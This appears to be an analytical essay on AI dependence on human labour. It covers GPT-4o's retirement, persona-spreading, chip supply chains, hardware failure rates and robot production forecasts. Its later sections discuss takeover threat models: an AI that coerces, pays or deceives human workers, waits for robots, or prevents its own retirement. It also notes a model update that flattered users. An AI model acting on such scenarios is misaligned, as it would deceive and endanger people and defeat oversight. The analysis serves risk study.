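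OpenAI ended GPT-4o's reprieve after six months, retiring it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 along with several other models. The company explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure may understate the model's appeal, because only users with paid plans could choose it. If one user in twenty had a paid plan, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. Software developers could still use GPT-4o after it left ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that the company also retired GPT-5.1 in March.

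| Model | Index score | Months from release to retirement from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128.8 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1 | 137.5 | 10 |
| o4-mini | 146.4 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 4 |

The higher-scoring models were retired sooner after release, mostly because they were newer and OpenAI retired four of the five models on the same day. A similar table for almost any fast-improving technology would make improvement appear to shorten a product's life.

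Users' attachment to GPT-4o thus only delayed its retirement. Some of its traits lasted longer. OpenAI says the protests led it to give GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and to let users adjust their warmth. Designers can therefore carry a trait that people like into later models, even if those models inherit no weights from the earlier one. People's preferences also conflict. In April 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it made the model flatter users too much.

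### Personas that users pass on

Some users went further than asking for a model back and tried to spread a persona that had appeared in their conversations. Adele Lopez described the practice in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong that draws largely on public Reddit posts. Many of the personas claimed to be conscious and talked about spirals and recursion. Users posted text meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, or saved instructions for recreating their own in a new conversation or on another company's model. Most cases involved GPT-4o.

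If the posted text does carry some of a persona's traits to new conversations, personas loosely meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because they also differ from one another and some texts attract more imitators than others. A persona can spread by persuading people, without hacking skill. Nothing in these reports suggests that the personas that spread were better at other tasks.

The evidence for copying is weak. Enthusiasts are the most likely to post, and nobody knows how many users tried a text and got nothing unusual. Similar personas could also arise independently because they come from the same model. When Anthropic let pairs of Claude Opus 4 instances talk freely in 2025, the conversations regularly drifted into spiritual themes and discussions of consciousness, although no user had passed on a persona. Two Reddit users may therefore describe the same spirals without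 any copying between them.

Researchers could run a simple controlled test by giving the posted texts to some new accounts and unrelated texts of the same length to others, then asking judges who don't know which texts each account received to identify the persona. They would also need to measure how many new personas each persona produces. If 500 people read a typical post and one reader in 1,000 develops a lasting persona, each persona produces an average of 0.5 new ones. The population would then shrink unless models kept producing new personas by themselves. GPT-4o's retirement offers another test, because personas that depended on its style should have become rarer after February 2026.

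### Competition for customers

Customers can switch from one AI model to another without anyone losing anything. Suppose a firm replaces its translators with one AI model and later switches to a better one. OpenRouter's figures would include the switch but not the translators' lost jobs. The platform's weekly traffic rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, but those totals do not separate work that people used to do from work that nobody would have paid a person for. The Remote Labor Index compares AI with freelancers, but it measures whether AI can do their projects, not whether freelancers lose those projects to AI.

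The records also cover only models that people wanted to run. Customers paid for the chips, developers kept the servers going, and OpenAI could remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on a date it chose. None of these models had to take land, energy or income from people who opposed it, so a model's popularity is weak evidence of whether it could.

Human choice is also becoming less direct. By 2026, coding and other agents dominated the largest applications on OpenRouter, so a person who picks a default model once may set off millions of requests without looking at any of them. If agents also began to choose the models without human review, the same usage figures would start to be evidence of something closer to the ecosystem scenario.

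## Whether AI systems could persist without human labour

People still make the chips, run the power stations and repair what breaks. If they stopped, even the most popular AI system would have to do this work itself or die out. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a test: whether AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra calls a population that passes this test self-sufficient. Such a population would have an absolute fitness of at least one without any human labour.

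In *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, the geneticist Bodmer (2022) recalls a meeting at which the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy tried to persuade him that computers would evolve to succeed humans. Bodmer thinks this cannot happen unless computers learn to replicate entirely without human intervention and keep getting better at it. Copying a file is only part of such replication, because every copy needs a machine to run on.

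### From quartz to a working chip

Most AI models run on accelerators, chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) that do many calculations at once. To make the silicon for these chips, miners dig up quartz and furnace crews heat it with carbon. Chemical plants then purify the silicon until only about one atom in a billion is an impurity. Other factories melt it, grow it into a large crystal and slice the crystal into wafers. The pots used for melting are made of unusually pure quartz, much of it from around the small town of Spruce Pine, North Carolina, where a hurricane halted mining in September 2024.

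A chip factory takes about three months to build the circuits on each wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Automatic vehicles carry the wafers, but technicians still replace worn parts, recalibrate machines and track down faults. Another plant joins the processor to stacks of memory chips. Finally, electricians, plumbers and network engineers install the finished accelerator in a building with power and cooling.

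Each stage of the AI supply chain has its own suppliers of things like explosives, acids, lenses, trucks and spare parts. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate, the journalist Timothy B. Lee points out that if a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to work at that mine. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI population. She would like someone to map the whole chain and track how that number changes.

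Some of the necessary knowledge may not be written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks everyone else might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine from causing a problem. According to the World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026), the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has had its own experts help build its Arizona plant, yet the plant will start years behind the company's best ones. This supports Lee only weakly, because Taiwan's government also restricts the export of the newest processes.

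### How fast the hardware would wear out

Without new chips, an AI population would have to run on the hardware it already had. Measured failure rates vary widely, mostly because they count different events. Meta's training of its Llama 3 models on about 16,000 GPUs stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes 58.7% of these stops to GPU problems. If each problem had permanently destroyed one GPU, Meta would have lost GPUs at a rate of about 10% a year. The real loss was probably lower, because restarting fixes many such faults.

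The data scientist David Bader, quoted in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025), says that about 9% of GPUs fail each year, compared with 5% of ordinary processors. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that 2% to 5% of IBM's hardware failed each month, and that many of these failures required vendor repairs. Without repairs, a fleet failing at those monthly rates would lose 22% to 46% of its hardware in a year.

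Other records suggest that chips can last longer than three years. Google still runs AI chips that are seven or eight years old at full capacity, Fortune (2025) reports. In the best-cooled part of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, more than 95% of the GPUs survived three years, a loss of less than 2% a year. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke traced a common claim that AI chips last three years at most to a single anonymous source.

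Companies often replace chips that still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a chip becomes uneconomic once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output earns. An AI population that could not get new chips would have no reason to retire the old ones early, so the relevant limit is how long chips physically last.

The table shows how much of a fleet would remain without replacements at assumed loss rates. The middle rate is close to Bader's figure, but nobody has measured permanent losses in a large AI fleet without human maintenance.

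| Assumed annual loss | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 30% | 70% | 17% | 3% | less than 0.1% |

Better software could make up for some of the lost hardware. Cotra suggests that AI systems might first fit more copies onto the same hardware, for example by training smaller models to imitate larger ones. If 10% of chips were lost each year, each doubling of copies per chip would make up for about six and a half years of losses, and ten doublings for about 66 years, but such improvements must eventually run out.

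Hardware losses may also come in bursts. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) found in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* that Titan's 18,688 GPUs needed three rounds of rework in nearly seven years. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports that many began to fail from 2016 because one kind of resistor on their circuit boards was corroding. This was a small case of many GPUs failing from one cause, and Titan recovered because people could rework the boards.

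Software can keep a training job running when machines break. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe Meta's system for this. With 100,000 GPUs, something fails every 18 minutes. If the whole job has to restart each time, which takes about ten minutes, useful training fills only 44% of the time. Letting the unaffected groups of GPUs continue raises that to 80%. But the software only takes faulty servers out of use and doesn't repair them. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes another automated system, reports that the main delay in repairing its machines was waiting for outside technicians.

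Other parts of a data centre may fail before the chips do. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,168 GPUs over 855 days. The whole system went down eight times, never because of a GPU. Networks caused three of the outages, file systems two, maintenance two, and a tornado that disrupted the power supply caused one. Data centres usually keep only enough diesel for a few days of backup power. If everyone disappeared, most data centres would probably stop within weeks, while nearly all their chips still worked. The table therefore applies only to an AI population that can already keep its power and cooling running.

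### Whether this dependence protects people

A post from the research group AI Impacts argues that an AI system that killed everyone would probably doom itself. An AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them, and it cannot survive without a supply chain that people run. It might believe it could do the work itself, but it would be risking its survival on untested skills. To be sure of those skills, it would have to practise making chips or running a power grid, which people would notice more easily than hidden intentions.

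The argument does not cover an AI that is indifferent to its own survival, as the post acknowledges. It also assumes that somebody plans ahead. If many AI systems compete, each might gain by taking resources that people need, while the damage to the supply chain falls on all the systems. In Lo and Zhao's model, dependence protects people without any planning, but only because the AI population weakens as the human population shrinks.

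Even an AI that plans ahead could take control while it still needs human labour, by keeping people as workers. Cotra thinks AI systems might rule the world while still depending on people for important physical tasks. She and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do what an AI tells them. This kind of dependence protects people's lives much better than it protects their freedom. Lee thinks such a society could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people would refuse.

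How well an AI's need for human labour protects human lives depends on how many workers it needs. Cotra thinks millions of robots might need only thousands of human helpers, in which case a small number of willing or coerced workers could be enough. Lee thinks tens of millions of workers would be more realistic. A workforce that large would need farms, schools and hospitals, and would be harder to control.

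An AI could also pay or deceive workers. If it controlled enough money, it could keep much of the supply chain going by placing ordinary orders. A technician who replaces a failed server already works for wages and rarely knows what the server is used for. AI Impacts thinks it would be hard to persuade everyone with the relevant skills, since they are scattered across the world, but most of them would not need persuading. Deception would get harder if the public learned what was happening.

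An AI could wait until robots are good enough to replace human labour. The Existential Risk Observatory argues that once people had lost control, an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans. This argument is strong if the AI's position is already secure. A model that its developer is likely to retire within a year or two can't wait decades, unless it first prevents its retirement or its successors share its goals.

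People might keep AI dependent on human labour so that they can bargain with it. Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, considers this option but warns that it could entrench conflict if AI systems are meant to preserve themselves.

### How soon robots could build robots

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not by early 2036, and possible by 2031. Lee puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. They disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mainly their control software, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies also need much improvement, especially their hands, energy efficiency and durability.

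Factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Output had been doubling every six months, but the robots were mostly for research and marketing because they could do little useful work. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into strong, slow movement. The current supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume people run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that help build robots.

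The number of working robots depends on both how many robots factories make and how long each one lasts. If a robot lasts five years, an output of 3 million a year can sustain 15 million, which approaches the tens of millions of workers in Cotra's guess. If it lasts a week, the same output sustains only about 58,000. Lee illustrates this point with a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week. He adds that robots often spread more slowly than expected. Six years after he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus, their maker had grown, but its robots were still not everywhere.

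Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, is much more optimistic about growth. He assumes that AI can already do all human cognitive work and could also control robots. He uses US government tables that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates that if machines did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made, its physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If half the output went to people, it would double every 20 months.

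Growth would be slower in the early years because the automated factories do not exist yet. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time. Building the robots is a small part of the problem. Denain and Rivière's figures imply that one worker in a humanoid factory could make roughly 80 to 250 robots a year, but growth in Binder's model is much slower because mines, power stations and factories have to multiply too.

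In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, researchers at Forethought, consider the case for even faster growth, with output doubling every week. They describe a progression from AI directing human workers, to machines that copy themselves, to manufacturing with atomic precision. Natural resources would soon limit such growth. After about 40 weeks, one tonne of machinery that doubled weekly would weigh as much as everything people have built.

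At the other extreme, Yamakawa lists 21 technologies that a self-sustaining AI would need, including self-repair, spare parts and a lasting energy supply, and concludes that developing them all could take more than a century at current levels of technology. But his difficulty ratings came from chatbots, so they are weak evidence about timing.

Binder calculates how fast an automated economy could grow, while Cotra and Lee mostly disagree about when such an economy could exist. Cotra expects firms to train AI on the work of fab technicians to capture their tacit knowledge, because chips are so scarce that automation would be profitable. She thinks a sufficiently general AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Lee doubts that replacing the technicians would make a fab much faster, since machines already do most of its routine work. The evidence so far favours caution about the date, because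 no one has yet shown that general-purpose robots can keep even one difficult production line running for years without people.

### What humans and machines can recover from

Human bodies heal their own cuts and use food and water to produce children. People live on every inhabited continent, many of them far from any city. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND notes that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team concluded that even a war using every nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors.

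The team found two plausible routes to extinction. One was a combination of engineered pathogens, though an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The other was the release of a few hundred million tonnes of extremely powerful greenhouse gases. Vermeer argues that an AI would have to keep working without human support to complete the extinction. This is less clear for the gases, which can last for hundreds or thousands of years and, if there were enough of them, could keep heating the planet after the AI had stopped running.

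No virus that infects people can infect AI systems, and an operator can store copies of a model in many countries. But a stored copy cannot run again without a working computer, electricity and someone or something to load it, and the tape or disk that holds it will eventually decay. Copies with the same weights also share the same flaws, and most advanced chips come from a few suppliers. Cotra mentions geomagnetic storms as another danger. A severe one could damage the large transformers that power grids rely on, which can take more than a year to replace even with human industry intact.

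Suppose a disaster destroyed 99.99% of humans and 99.99% of a fleet of 10 million AI accelerators. At 1% growth a year, the human population would need more than 900 years to recover. The AI population could fill its remaining 1,000 accelerators with copies within hours. If the chip factories and their suppliers had survived, it might regain its former size within a few years. Otherwise, it would never recover unless it could rebuild them. Humans would recover more slowly, but they could start again with hand tools and seeds.

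Most people now depend on industry as well. Without fuel, fertiliser and transport, billions might starve, so human civilisation is much more fragile than the human species. But the species would go extinct only if no group large enough to reproduce survived.

A small AI remnant could also last a long time. Suppose a million solar-powered devices each held a small model of the kind that might spread among household electronics, and 10% of them failed every year. It would take about 130 years for the number to fall to one. The population would shrink throughout, with a fitness of 0.9 per year, because the devices could copy files but not make new devices. Such a remnant could be a nuisance or a danger to human survivors, and it might grow again if they rebuilt the chip industry, but it could not rebuild that industry itself.

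### How greater capability could raise autonomy

More capable AI could remove many of these obstacles. It could learn undocumented skills faster, diagnose faults from less evidence and redesign products so that clumsy robots could make them. Lee suggests, for example, that machines could have bigger knobs for robots with poor hands. Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI might bypass the present supply chain by developing microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. That would give AI some of the resilience of bacteria. Lee accepts that clever enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might take decades.

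Better performance at other tasks would not automatically enable AI systems to persist without human labour. An AI might know how to run a power station, but if people had never given it the robots to do so, it would lose power soon after people disappeared. Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate as soon as they can, because it would be faster and cheaper. Lee expects them to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire someone for the rest, because a simple robot with a human helper often costs less than a robot that can do everything.

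Binder points out that if people had to do only one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The tasks left to people matter little for growth while people are available to do them, but production could stop entirely if they were not. An economy could therefore become far more productive yet be no more able to run without human labour.

Greater capability can reduce autonomy if the best models need the newest chips. Suppose one model runs only on chips from a single advanced factory, while a weaker model runs on older chips that dozens of simpler factories can make. Customers may prefer the stronger model while trade continues. But if the advanced factory closed permanently, the stronger model could run out of hardware while the weaker one kept growing.
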